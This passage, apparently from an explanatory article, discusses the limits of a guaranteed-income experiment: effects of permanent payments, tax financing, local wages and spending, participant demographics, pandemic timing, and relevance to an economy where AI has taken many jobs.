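A permanent income might reduce work more than three years of payments did, because people could leave a job without worrying about how to pay the rent in year four. It might instead reduce work less, because some recipients may have treated the three years as a rare chance to take a break, and permanent payments would let them wait. Over a longer period, people might also invest more in education, or attitudes toward work might change.

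Nobody's taxes went up to pay for the experiment. A national program would need a lot of revenue, and higher tax rates would reduce the reward for working. Taxes also make people poorer, which by itself gives them a reason to work more. Vivalt and colleagues point out that this added work would not simply cancel out the drop in work among recipients, because people with higher incomes seem to respond more strongly to a change in income.

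The recipients were also too thinly spread to affect local wages, rents or prices. If a whole city received the money and many people cut their hours, employers might have to raise pay, which could lead some of them to work more again. Extra spending could also create jobs, but an experiment that compares recipients with their neighbors cannot detect gains that both groups share. The Economic Security Project cites an estimate that a two-year pilot in Cook County, Illinois, added $5.4 million a year in local spending and supported 60 jobs.

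Because the participants were fairly young and had low or moderate incomes, the results may not apply to people close to retirement, who could use the money to stop working for good, or to people with high salaries. The experiment also ran at an unusual time, with pandemic benefits in the first year and a strong recovery in jobs and high inflation later. Corinth and Mayhew found no clear link between when a pilot ran and its effect on employment, but all 30 pilots ran during or soon after the pandemic, so their comparison doesn't include normal times.

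They also question whether the results would hold in an economy where AI has taken many jobs, the prospect that interested Altman. Most of the recipients who worked less could find work, so their choices are weak evidence of how people would use a guaranteed income if jobs were scarce.
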